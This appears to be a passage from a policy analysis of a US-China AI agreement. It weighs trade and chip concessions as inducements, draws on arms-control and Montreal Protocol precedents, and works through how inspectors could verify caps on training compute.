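MacCarthy suggests that a neutral body set safety standards covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and that authorized auditors certify models that meet them. Open Chinese models would need the same certificate before American cloud providers or sites such as Hugging Face could host them. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has proposed platforms on which countries would recognize one another's safety assessments, so this is one of the few ideas with some support on both sides.

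Such a rule would also affect competition within each country, which trade concessions cannot do. But like any test before release, it would not cover models a company kept for its own use. Governments might also design the tests to keep foreign products out. MacCarthy suspects that some American officials would like to protect AI companies from Chinese competitors, much as high tariffs protect American carmakers.

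Delay is a further problem. Abiri argues that good regulation can be fast, and notes that reforms at the US drug regulator cut its median review time from 26.6 months to about 9.9. But even ten months is longer than the American lead in AI. AI tests would have to be much quicker, and the testers would need far more money. In 2023 Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million for two years, which Chatham House says is less than the biggest private laboratories spend in a week.

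Sharing the benefits of AI would make coming second less damaging. The parties could promise to sell one another certified models on equal terms, or reserve computing time for countries without their own data centers. Xi has offered developing countries 5,000 places in training programs and an AI weather-warning system for 30 of them. The aid is useful but far too small to change how anyone feels about losing the race.

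The two leading powers would also doubt each other's promises. This year American officials used export controls to decide which US models the public could have, and MacCarthy calls this a kill switch that could cut off foreign users overnight. A government that had seen this would want more than a written assurance of access. A country also cannot share a military advantage with the rival that the advantage is meant to deter.

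Limits on subsidies would restrict China more than the United States, even if they applied equally to both. Beijing has earmarked two trillion yuan, about $295 billion, for a network of data centers over five years, The Business Times reports. That averages $59 billion a year. American companies are spending about twelve times as much in 2026, mostly their own or borrowed money. China would presumably ask for a ceiling on private spending too, which would in effect cap computing power.

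The fourth premise therefore holds best for competition among companies, where a common rule can let each company be cautious without losing ground to its competitors. It holds in part for the fear of falling behind economically. It is weakest for the fear of a rival's military lead, which a verified limit on what the rival can build would probably ease more than any promise to share would.

### Too many drivers, too little time

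Critics of a broad agreement doubt that any treaty could address so many deep-rooted drivers. Chatham House considers proactive, coordinated governance of AI unlikely, and expects a durable system to emerge only after a crisis, if at all. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that the United States and China both see superintelligence as a prize they must not lose. Negotiators might settle chips and tariffs and still face the dispute over Taiwan, military competition, and companies that have promised investors enormous growth.

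The shortage of time makes the objection more serious. Qiushi observes that countries often take years to agree on a single technical standard. If Amodei is right that dangerous agent swarms could arrive within a year, governments that insisted on resolving their economic rivalry first would almost certainly have no agreement in time. Even if the swarms arrive several years later than he forecasts, a treaty covering trade, investment and military competition might come too late.

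In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding favor proceeding one field at a time, in agriculture, education, healthcare, environmental monitoring and cybersecurity. They analyzed 714 policy documents from the United Nations, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found that the four bodies' approaches to AI complement one another. Most of the documents came from NATO and the OECD, and China belongs to neither, so the finding is weak evidence of what China would sign. Of the five fields, only cybersecurity concerns the dangers that worry Amodei. Still, governments could start work in any of them without settling who leads in AI.

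The reply is strongest against the idea that an agreement should wait for a general settlement. It does not show that a strict narrow treaty would be easy, because the obstacles Chatham House describes, American reluctance to accept limits and Chinese reluctance to accept inspectors, would also block a cap on training runs. The reply also leaves room for addressing one driver at a time. The two governments could agree on a common release test while still disputing tariffs, chips and Taiwan.

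## Using trade as an inducement, a threat or a sanction

A test that every laboratory must pass before release may suit both governments without any added inducement. A limit that burdens one more than the other is harder to agree on, and trade is an obvious thing to offer or withhold to secure it. Tying AI limits to trade in this way is called issue linkage, and even a narrow agreement can use it.

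Issue linkage has a reputation for being coercive, and Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, thought that most of the well-known attempts were. Countries that dominated one field, or could veto progress in it, were trying to extend that power into other fields. But Tollison and Willett also described linkage that works like ordinary exchange. If two governments care most about different issues, each can give way on the one that matters less to it. Both can gain from the package even though one or the other would have refused a deal on either issue alone.

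Cash would serve the same purpose as lower tariffs, but governments rarely pay each other for concessions, and Congress seems unlikely to pay China to build its AI models more slowly. Lower tariffs are easier to defend because they also benefit American importers.

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the list of issues as something negotiators choose, much as they choose their offers. Adding an issue can create or widen the zone of possible agreement, the range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal, but it can also shrink or eliminate that zone. Sometimes a new issue merely lets the stronger side take more.

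Sebenius applied the same analysis to adding parties. In one example with invented numbers, the owner of a risky business expects it to be worth 100 but would accept 90 for certain. The only buyer dislikes risk more and will pay at most 80, so there is no sale. If the buyer finds three equally cautious partners and they split the business evenly, the total discount for risk falls from 20 to 5. Together they can offer 95, and the owner sells.

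A chip deal with China would need extra parties because the most advanced chipmaking machines come from ASML, and the United States could not offer them without the Dutch government's agreement. New parties would bring their own demands. In a literature review, Vaaßen repeats Tollison and Willett's warning that linkage becomes hard to negotiate when many parties take part or when each represents many interests. Even in talks with China alone, an American negotiator has to satisfy farmers, chipmakers, AI companies and members of Congress who want tighter controls.

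### An example with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. If the two states race, each gets 0, which is a baseline and doesn't mean that racing is harmless. If both hold back, the leading state gets 4 because it is safer and still ahead. The trailing state is safer too, but it dislikes being kept in second place so much that it gets −1. It refuses to hold back, even though the two states together would have been 3 better off.

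Now the leading state adds a trade concession, such as lower tariffs, that lowers its own payoff by 2 and raises the trailing state's by 2. The leading state ends up with 2 and the trailing state with 1. Both prefer this to racing, so there is a deal they would both accept.

If the concession is advanced chips and it lowers the leading state's payoff by 6, to −2, that state rejects the agreement, however much the chips are worth to the trailing state.

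The leading state could also use a threat. If it can lower the trailing state's payoff without a deal from 0 to −2, the trailing state would prefer a deal that gives it −1.

| Offer | Leading state | Trailing state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal, both race | 0 | 0 | Baseline |
| Mutual restraint alone | +4 | −1 | Trailing state refuses |
| Restraint plus a trade concession | +2 | +1 | Deal |
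| Restraint plus advanced chips | −2 | +1 | Leading state refuses |
| Restraint under a threat that makes refusal worth −2 | +4 | −1 | Deal, if the trailing state believes the threat |

A concession works here if the trailing state gains more than 1 from it and the leading state loses less than 4. So negotiators should look for things that China values highly and the United States can spare.

The −1 is the most important number, and Chinese reactions to this autumn's calls for a slowdown suggest that it should indeed be negative. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua, quoted in Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, said that American companies want everyone else to slow down while they keep going. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke notes that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become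 another way to contain the country. State-linked commentary is partly bargaining, though. If Chinese leaders came to fear losing control of AI as much as some American leaders do, restraint might be worth more than 0 to them and they would need no inducement.

### Chips for safety

China has asked most clearly for chips, so several people have considered offering them in return for safety commitments. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, defended the chip controls in 2023. He changed his mind this year after eight days in China and some 30 conversations, in which people kept raising AI safety unprompted. In an interview with The Wire China shortly before the Beijing summit in May, he said loosening or removing the controls was a "sweetener" worth considering if it secured an agreement.

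Mallaby would have the United States give up the controls only in exchange for a deal with China modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. Both governments would review models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither would allow the most powerful open-weight models. He thinks other countries would have to go along because none has a complete AI industry. He argues that the United States would be giving up something of limited value, since the controls have left China only about six months behind.

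Mallaby's friend Chris McGuire, whose plan for widening the American lead is described earlier, expects the controls to matter more as training runs grow. If American companies also restrict access to their models, Chinese developers will find it harder to use distillation to make up for missing chips. Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School, also a friend of Mallaby's, doubts the nuclear comparison. He argues that warheads are fairly easy to distinguish from power stations in a treaty, but that an unacceptable use of AI is much harder to define. Mallaby's Chinese translator warned him that the talk of safety came from an elite, and that the Communist Party had little wish to do anything but accelerate.

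Estimates of what the United States would lose by freely selling H200 chips to China are large. The Institute for Progress, quoted in Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working*, calculated that if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from chips made in 2026 as China would. Free sales of the H200 would shrink that advantage. Chinese laboratories could then build supercomputers about as good as the best American ones, though training would cost roughly 50% more. The calculation covers only hardware, and a lead in hardware has so far produced a much smaller lead in models. Still, it explains why an American official might put the loss nearer to 6 than to 2.

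People on both sides of this debate tend to overlook that the leading state's loss from supplying chips also depends on what China promises in return. Under Mallaby's rules, a Chinese laboratory could submit every public model for review and still use American chips to train a stronger one for the army. A verified cap on training would rule that out, and China could use the chips only to run models it was allowed to have. If the cap reduced the loss from 6 to 3, the leading state in the example would have a net gain of 1, and a deal would be possible again. The loss would not fall to zero, because spare chips could still run large numbers of agents. But trading chips for a cap that inspectors can check is much better than trading them for promises about releases.

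### What Washington has already sold

The United States has already traded access to chips for money. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of AI chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Trump had first asked for 20%, according to Bauerle Danzman (2026) in *A Strategy of Extraction*. In December he approved sales of the more powerful H200, apparently without getting anything from China in return, as Phillips-Robins (2025) pointed out in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*.

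A January rule then put a 25% tariff on those chips. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but no chips had shipped, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*. Beijing had told companies to pause their orders and buy domestic chips. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) had complained that China was getting the chips for very little and didn't even want them.

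This is a problem for anyone hoping to use H200s as an inducement. In the example, a concession worth less than 1 to the trailing state achieves nothing, however generous it looks in Washington. Besides looser controls in general, China has asked for relief on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. That would help Chinese companies make better chips of their own, so the benefit would outlast any single shipment. The concessions Beijing values most are therefore likely to be the ones Washington is most reluctant to make.

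Phillips-Robins suggests limiting the damage by keeping the number of chips small and using each shipment as leverage, as the administration has done in the Middle East, where a large announcement led to a trickle of exports. For an AI agreement, the United States could release a batch each time inspectors confirmed that China had kept to a limit. If China stopped complying, the United States would lose the chips it had already delivered but not the rest. China would probably want the same protection and make its own restraint depend on deliveries.

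Singer rejects any such exchange and considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. He is right that a general settlement is out of reach for now. But his objection to an exchange applies better to the talks on testing that he favors, for which Washington has little reason to make concessions, than to a cap. A cap denies the trailing state its chance to catch up, so an American government that wants one will have to offer something or apply pressure.

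### Goldstein and Salib's proposal

In October 2026 the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib proposed a bigger exchange. The usual objection to slowing AI down is that China would carry on, so they argue that any serious plan for "pacing", their word for a deliberate slowdown at the frontier, has to include a deal that Beijing might accept.

The United States now tries to hold back Chinese AI by restricting chips. One proposal calls this policy "throttling" and would have the United States give it up in exchange for a mutual agreement to slow down. Until then, the threat of throttling would give China a reason to want an agreement. The term can mislead, since the proposal doesn't involve cutting off trade in general.

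They admit that without throttling, Chinese systems could quickly catch up and might even take the lead. But they write, in a passage reproduced in Dog Shirt Daily's *Yeah, No*, that "accepting U.S.-China parity is likely the price" of a safety deal, because neither country would let the other pull far ahead. The proposal develops their earlier view. After DeepSeek's R1 matched recent American models, Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, called international collaboration the rational American response.

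In the example, they would remove the cause of the −1 instead of compensating for it. A trailing state that is allowed to catch up no longer has to fear being kept in second place. The leading state gives up part of its 4, and the deal benefits it only if the remaining gain in safety is worth more than the lead.

Many people in Washington would say that an AI agreement isn't worth concessions on chips. Amodei wants as large a lead as possible before any slowdown, and Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, found the same view on a recent visit to the capital. When she asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, no concession on chips will ever seem acceptable. Her observation suggests that opponents of the exchange have yet to say what lead would lead them to accept it, though it doesn't prove that parity would be safe.

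An easier alternative is for the United States to slow down alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that it could do this and keep most of its lead. By the paper's estimate, Chinese laboratories would be about twice as far behind as they are now if they could not follow American companies closely, for instance by distilling their models or copying methods they have already proved. If American companies held new models back for another six months, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and might be delayed by about as long.

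If that is correct, Washington has less need to offer China inducements to agree. But the article acknowledges that delaying releases does not slow what laboratories build in private. Limits on computing power would slow that work, but the article predicts that the United States would lose part of its lead as a result. Acting alone would also not address the risk of a Chinese laboratory losing control of its own system.

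### When a threat is believable

In the example, the leading state loses nothing by making the threat as long as it works. Suppose that carrying it out would reduce the leading state's payoff by 1, through lost sales and retaliation. If the trailing state refuses the deal anyway, the leading state gets 0 by backing down and −1 by following through, so it prefers to back down. The trailing state can foresee this, so it has no reason to give in.

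Trump started a tariff war with China in 2025 and backed down after China retaliated effectively, as GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* recounts. The two sides then agreed on a truce in Busan. Beijing therefore has good reason to doubt that Washington would severely disrupt trade to secure an AI agreement.

A threat over chips is more believable, because many American officials would restrict them even if China offered nothing. But a threat only works if the target expects relief once it complies, and China may conclude that the controls would stay whatever it signed. GZERO Media expects Congress to attach more chip controls to the annual defense bill. It describes the November rule on rented chips as an attempt to calm a scandal over Nvidia's sales to companies suspected of diverting chips to China. The rule set no conditions for Beijing to meet,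 so Beijing could do nothing to have it lifted. The threat Goldstein and Salib have in mind would need clear conditions, and probably a Congress willing to honor them.

China is already subject to the controls, so they are part of its baseline without a deal. An American negotiator may regard lifting them as a generous concession. But Mallaby thinks the Chinese can hardly see the controls as anything but aggression. If so, lifting them would only end a wrong, and China might feel it owed little in return.

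### Nixon and the Soviet Union

Richard Nixon made linkage famous. When he took office in January 1969, the Soviet Union was ready to discuss limits on strategic weapons. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, delayed the talks because they hoped for Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War and calming the Middle East. They believed the two powers could not cooperate for long on one issue while confronting each other over others.

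The Soviet Union did not help on Vietnam, but the arms talks opened in Helsinki that November anyway. The United States wanted them too, because the Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly and delay would give it time to add more.

In May 1972 it was Moscow's turn to decide whether to link arms control to the Vietnam War. Two weeks before a summit there, Nixon ordered the mining of Haiphong, the North Vietnamese port where Soviet ships unloaded supplies. Leonid Brezhnev went ahead with the summit anyway, and he and Nixon signed the first agreements limiting strategic missiles and missile defenses.

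Each government had found the arms talks too valuable to sacrifice over Vietnam. Defenders of linkage can fairly argue that the prospect of a deal and more trade helped keep Moscow quiet about Haiphong, but Nixon had asked for far more in 1969. His demand was also vague, since Soviet leaders could not simply order North Vietnam to make peace and nobody had specified how much help would be enough.

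The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in October 1972 that Soviet goods would get normal American tariffs. Congress then made those tariffs depend on free emigration, through an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik that became law in January 1975. Moscow rejected the trade agreement within days. Nearly 35,000 Jews had left the Soviet Union in 1973, but only about 13,000 left in 1975. Other factors, including cooling relations, affected these numbers, but the amendment failed to raise them at first. If an American president promised China looser chip controls, Congress could similarly add a condition that Beijing found humiliating.

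Nixon did better with Japan, obtaining limits on its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since 1945. He wanted one specific thing and held another that Japan badly wanted and could get from nobody else. A swap of computing limits for chip licenses would resemble the Okinawa bargain more than the Soviet one, if both sides wrote down exactly what each had to do. The comparison makes the swap look a little more promising than it is, because Japan was an ally that depended on American protection.

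### Joint penalties

Linkage can also help after everyone has signed. The theory comes from research on price-fixing. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) examines when companies that meet in several markets find it easier to keep prices high. A company that undercuts its rivals gains customers for a while, then suffers in the price war that follows. Fear of that war is more than enough to deter undercutting in some markets but too weak in others. Companies that meet in both kinds of market can respond to undercutting in one with a price war in both, so the extra deterrence in the first helps keep prices high in the second. This harms customers, but governments can use the same mechanism to support a treaty.

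Suppose a state gains 5 by secretly breaking an AI limit, and keeps that gain even if it is caught, because nobody can untrain a finished model. (The earlier calculation about evasion assumed that a state lost the gain if caught.) If the other state responds by ending AI cooperation, the cheating state loses 3. The threat of this response never deters cheating, because the cheating state would still be 2 ahead even if detection were certain.

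If the other state also ends trade cooperation, the cheater loses a further 4, which brings the total penalty to 7. When inspectors detect cheating with probability p, the expected penalty is 7p. Cheating no longer brings a net gain once 7p reaches 5, at p = 5/7, or about 71%. With the trade penalty added, good but imperfect inspection is enough to enforce an agreement that AI penalties alone could not enforce at all.

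However, joint penalties can put trade at risk. Suppose that breaking the trade promises would be visible to everyone and would bring a quick gain of 3 and a penalty of 4. The trade agreement would hold on its own. Once the two agreements are linked, a state that intends to cheat might as well break both. It would gain 8 and lose 7, and both agreements would fail. In this example, the link works only if the gain from breaking the trade promises is no more than 2.

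Neubauer (1999) notes that pooling deterrents across markets makes no difference when the companies and the markets are all alike, because then no market has any deterrent to spare for another. Trade and AI are different enough for pooling to help, at least in principle. Both countries would lose a lot in a trade war, and each can see within days whether the other has raised its tariffs, whereas a hidden training run might escape notice for months.

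The two losses may also interact. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* applies the theory to governments and finds that linking issues adds enforcement power when they are substitutes and reduces it when they are complements. Roughly, two issues are substitutes when cooperation on one cushions the loss of cooperation on the other. A country without an AI agreement might still count on stable trade, so losing both would hurt more than the sum of losing each alone. If joint losses came to 10 instead of 7, inspectors would need to catch only half of all cheats.

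When two issues are complements, cooperation on one is worth less without cooperation on the other. An AI agreement, for example, might be worth little to two countries already in a trade war. If losing both kinds of cooperation meant a loss of only 5, joint penalties would deter violations only when detection was certain. The paper suggests that governments may do better to assign complementary issues to separate, independent agencies. The US government has done nearly the opposite by giving Scott Bessent a leading role in both trade and AI.

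It is hard to say which of these describes the United States and China. Their AI dialogue began during a trade truce, which may have made it possible, but this is only one case.

A joint penalty also hurts the state that imposes it. In 2025 the Trump administration refrained from new export controls or sanctions in response to Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the trade truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). Such a government might still risk trade over a secret training run that endangered everyone, but its rival could reasonably bet that it wouldn't. Smaller penalties fixed in advance, such as a tariff increase on a set list of goods, would be easier to carry out than ending trade completely. They would deter less but also do less harm if inspectors accused someone wrongly.

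### The Montreal Protocol

Vaaßen reports a classification by the economist Giovanni Maggi that helps distinguish these cases. In negotiation linkage, governments bargain over two issues together, for example by trading access to chips for safety commitments. In enforcement linkage, a government that breaks one agreement is penalized on another issue. In participation linkage, governments use one issue to draw other countries into an agreement on another. The best-known success of participation linkage is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

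The protocol required its parties to stop importing these chemicals from countries that had not joined within a year of its entry into force, and later to stop exporting to them as well. The ban was later extended to products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose both suppliers and customers. The parties could exempt a country that met the same limits without joining.

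Poorer countries also got help. They had ten extra years to meet the first limits, and in 1990 the parties set up a fund to pay for the switch to substitutes. It started with $160 million for three years, with another $80 million to be added when China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Eventually every member of the United Nations ratified the protocol.

It is difficult to tell how much the trade restrictions contributed to this success, because the fund and the extra time were introduced at almost the same time, and the few companies that made most of the chemicals were already developing substitutes to sell. The timing of China's entry suggests that money mattered, but China would also have faced the restrictions if it had stayed out. The restrictions and the funding probably made each other more acceptable, since rich countries were offering to pay as well as making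 threats.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues follows a similar plan, denying AI chips to outsiders and offering access to infrastructure to reluctant governments that join. Member countries could refuse to sell chips to an outsider, but they could hardly refuse everything the outsider had made with AI. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced a similar difficulty when they considered banning goods made with the controlled chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. They dropped the idea as unworkable in 1993 because a customs officer could not tell by looking at a clean circuit board whether the chemicals had been used. Software written by a forbidden AI model would pose the same problem.

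Buying participation in an AI agreement would also cost far more than the ozone fund did. The enlarged ozone fund was $240 million, which American technology companies spend on AI in about three hours at their 2026 rate, before adjusting for inflation. A fund could still give smaller countries computing time or certified models at a cost that rich governments would tolerate, but it could not compensate a major AI power for giving up its hopes of leading.

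The Montreal approach is therefore more likely to work on third countries than on China. If the United States and China both belonged to the club, an outsider would have almost nowhere else to buy advanced chips, so joining would be the obvious choice. If China stayed out, the club would be little more than the current export controls with extra members, and Huawei would have a reason to supply the countries the club excluded.

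## Verifying a limited agreement

A penalty deters cheating only if inspectors catch enough of it, and how much they can catch depends on what they have to observe. To check a cap on training, they need to know where the chips are and how they are being used. To check a promise that humans will approve military strikes, they would need to know how a foreign army makes decisions. Both obligations are narrow, but the second is much harder to verify.

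*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into three groups by the access they need. Some, such as satellite imagery, need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. Inspections need its consent. The rest depend on rules about hardware, such as a requirement that chips report their location. A limit on training would need methods from all three groups. Owners would declare their chips, governments would check that nobody had left any out, inspectors would visit the data centers, and someone would then have to establish what the chips were used for.

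### Declaring and locating chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives each party 120 days to list every cluster above 16 H100 equivalents, including the location, type and number of its chips. Parties must update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

Such a list shows only what the owners chose to report. Governments would compare it with the sales records of chipmakers and server companies, with electricity use, and with what builders and technicians tell them. One H100 chip draws about 700 watts, which Scher and colleagues compare to the power use of an average American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of them therefore uses as much power as a small city, and its power lines are visible in satellite images.

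New chips are fairly easy to track. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each one from the factory to its data center. But companies have already sold millions of AI chips, and nobody has a central register of them. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone.

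Inspectors would also find large sites much more easily than small ones. According to Scher and colleagues, a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their timetable seems optimistic given these doubts. Governments would register every cluster above 1,000 chips within ten days, every cluster above 100 within 100 days, and the rest within two years.

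### How small a site inspectors must find

At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, a training run large enough to be banned under the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations would take about five years on 16 chips, or about 29 days on 1,000 chips.

Scher and colleagues give shorter times, two years in one case and 12 days in the other. They assume 50% utilization and a less precise number format in which the chip works twice as fast. Their draft counts those faster operations in full, so a cautious negotiator should plan with the shorter times.

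The same arithmetic shows how small a site inspectors would have to find. If the parties want any secret run to take at least a year, no undeclared site may have more than about 80 chips. If they only want to prevent a run from finishing in the 90 days between two updates of the list, the maximum is about 320. Both numbers are far below the 10,000 chips at which Scher and colleagues are fairly confident of finding a site. They are unsure whether a site with 1,000 chips would be found, and such a site could finish a banned run in a month.

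Nobody can hide a very large site with 100,000 chips, but such a site could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, so an inspector who visited once a month would probably miss the run.

Better algorithms make the search harder every year, as the table shows for the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues assume.

| Years from now | Operations for what takes 10²⁴ today | Time on 16 chips | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
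|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months | 333 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 6.6 months | 111 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days | 37 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 22 days | 12 |

After four years, 12 chips could do as much in a month as 1,000 can today, and the draft would not require their owner to declare them. To preserve the original protection, the parties would have to divide both the training limit and the cluster limit by three every year, and within three years they would have to look for single chips.

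The draft lets the head of its technical body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. The factor of three is uncertain because it comes from a 2024 estimate of past progress. Automated research could increase it, although the draft's restrictions on research are meant to reduce it.

### What a declared cluster is doing

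*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, notes that a treaty can limit either processing speed or total operations. Inspectors can check processing speed by counting chips. To check total operations, they need to know what the chips did over weeks or months, but training a model and running one use the same basic arithmetic.

The simplest check is to confirm that the chips are switched off. The draft requires switching them off wherever inspectors cannot get enough assurance, but this would be very disruptive if hospitals or companies relied on them. Inspectors could also read the code running on the chips. This needs no new technology, but it would expose some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

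Limiting network speed would reveal less to inspectors. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a much smaller group can run a finished model and send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors would check the cables and install cameras but not need to see any code. The slow connections might be too slow for images and video, and new training methods could make the limits ineffective. A group of 128 chips could also finish a run of 10²⁴ operations by itself in about seven and a half months, so enforcing a cap as low as the draft's would require smaller groups or further checks.

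Another approach is to keep detailed records of each job, including saved copies of the model at various stages. Inspectors would pick short segments, rerun them in a data center that both sides trust, and check whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart say such a data center would be hard to achieve, because each side would have to believe that the facility leaked nothing to the other.

An operator could combine these methods to show that its unexplained computing time is too little for a banned run. At 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of them to rule out such a run. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99%.

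Even honest records may not be that exact, because developers often make chips repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a company that declares 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Network limits avoid this problem because chips that could not exchange data fast enough could not have taken part in a large run, whatever else they were doing.

The table shows how long Scher and Thiergart thought the main methods would take to develop.

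| Method | What it can establish | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | What owners say they have | Under a year |
| Counting chips and installing cameras | That declared chips are present and stay there | Under a year |
| Limits on network speed | That chips cannot join a large training run | Under a year |
| Chips that answer signals from several servers | Roughly where a chip is, without a visit | 2 to 4 years |
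| Running recorded work again | That the declared work really took place | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure processors that monitor AI chips | What kind of work a chip does, without revealing the code | 2 to 5 years |

These estimates date from November 2024. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chips and still expected their development to take two to five years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now but labor-intensive and incapable of continuous monitoring.

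*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, as raw evidence of what it was used for. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a similar design, in which devices on the network cables capture the evidence and inspectors check random samples of it on computers with no outside connection. In principle, such evidence could show whether a cluster ran only approved models. Both are research proposals, and neither would reveal an undeclared cluster.

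### Dangerous uses, military decisions and tests

Verifying a ban on a dangerous use requires checking what people ask a model to do. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to tell whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is being used for dangerous work. Many AI companies already screen requests for help with biological weapons, but it is unclear how much they catch. An inspector could examine a company's screening system and sample its logs, but there may be no company to inspect if the model's weights are public.

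The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is even harder to check. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work. An inspector could confirm that a weapon will not fire until a person presses a button, but not whether that person had time to think or simply approved whatever the software proposed. Operating manuals, exercises and the software of command systems would be better evidence, but even armies that comply have good reasons to keep those secret. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons has the same weakness.

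A rule that companies must test models before release is easier to monitor at first, because everyone can see when a model comes out. But Scher and Thiergart point out that outside testers must be sure that they have the same model customers will use, that neither side's secrets leak, and that the test measures what it is supposed to. Some chips have a sealed area that runs only code both sides have approved, which helps with the first two conditions, although a determined state might break into it. The third depends on better tests, because a model that passes a weak test may still be dangerous, and an inspector can confirm only that it passed.

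Governments would also have to check their own companies before they could assure anyone else. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian analysis of the incident channel, no US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and the White House seems to expect the leading laboratories to do most of their own testing. The main US government testing center has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, a Romanian report, says the center had still completed about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

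China's regulators have more power but are not necessarily better informed. They can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, according to The Indian Express, but no independent evaluator has a continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model. Delo adds that several ministries share responsibility for oversight, and that many of the best technical experts work at institutes with no authority to demand access. For now, each government would therefore rely heavily on what the other's companies report about themselves. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief, concludes that such reports cannot replace external verification.

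### Telling permitted research from banned research

*AI Dialogue with China*, an essay from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomes talks with Beijing but advises against signing anything. It argues that a research program complying with an AI treaty is "indistinguishable" from one violating it. The naval powers of the 1920s could limit the tonnage of their battleships, but AI has no equivalent measure, since the number of weights in a model is a poor guide to what it can do.

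R Street's main cautionary example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history, which the countries that complied did not anticipate. If the same happened with AI, an honest party would fall behind without knowing it.

The comparison with tonnage understates how well limits on training could be verified. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts chips and operations instead of weights, and although these also measure capability imperfectly, inspectors can check them. The Biological Weapons Convention is also an extreme case, because it has no inspectors. Inspectors under the later Chemical Weapons Convention have verified the destruction of most of the 97 production facilities its members have declared.

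R Street's argument is stronger for research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of them. That is less than half the number the draft would let anyone own without declaring them. Scher calls clusters that small "effectively undetectable", which is a significant concession because he is the draft's lead author.

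Scher thinks inspectors would have a better chance of detecting research once researchers tried an idea on a large scale. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone advancing the frontier would eventually need more chips. Researchers are also easier to find than their experiments. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of them matter, and he lists 28 possible ways to monitor or influence them and their employers, including interviews, whistleblower programs and automated code reviews.

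Some of these methods have good precedents. American regulators have stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Others are much weaker, such as polygraph tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening.

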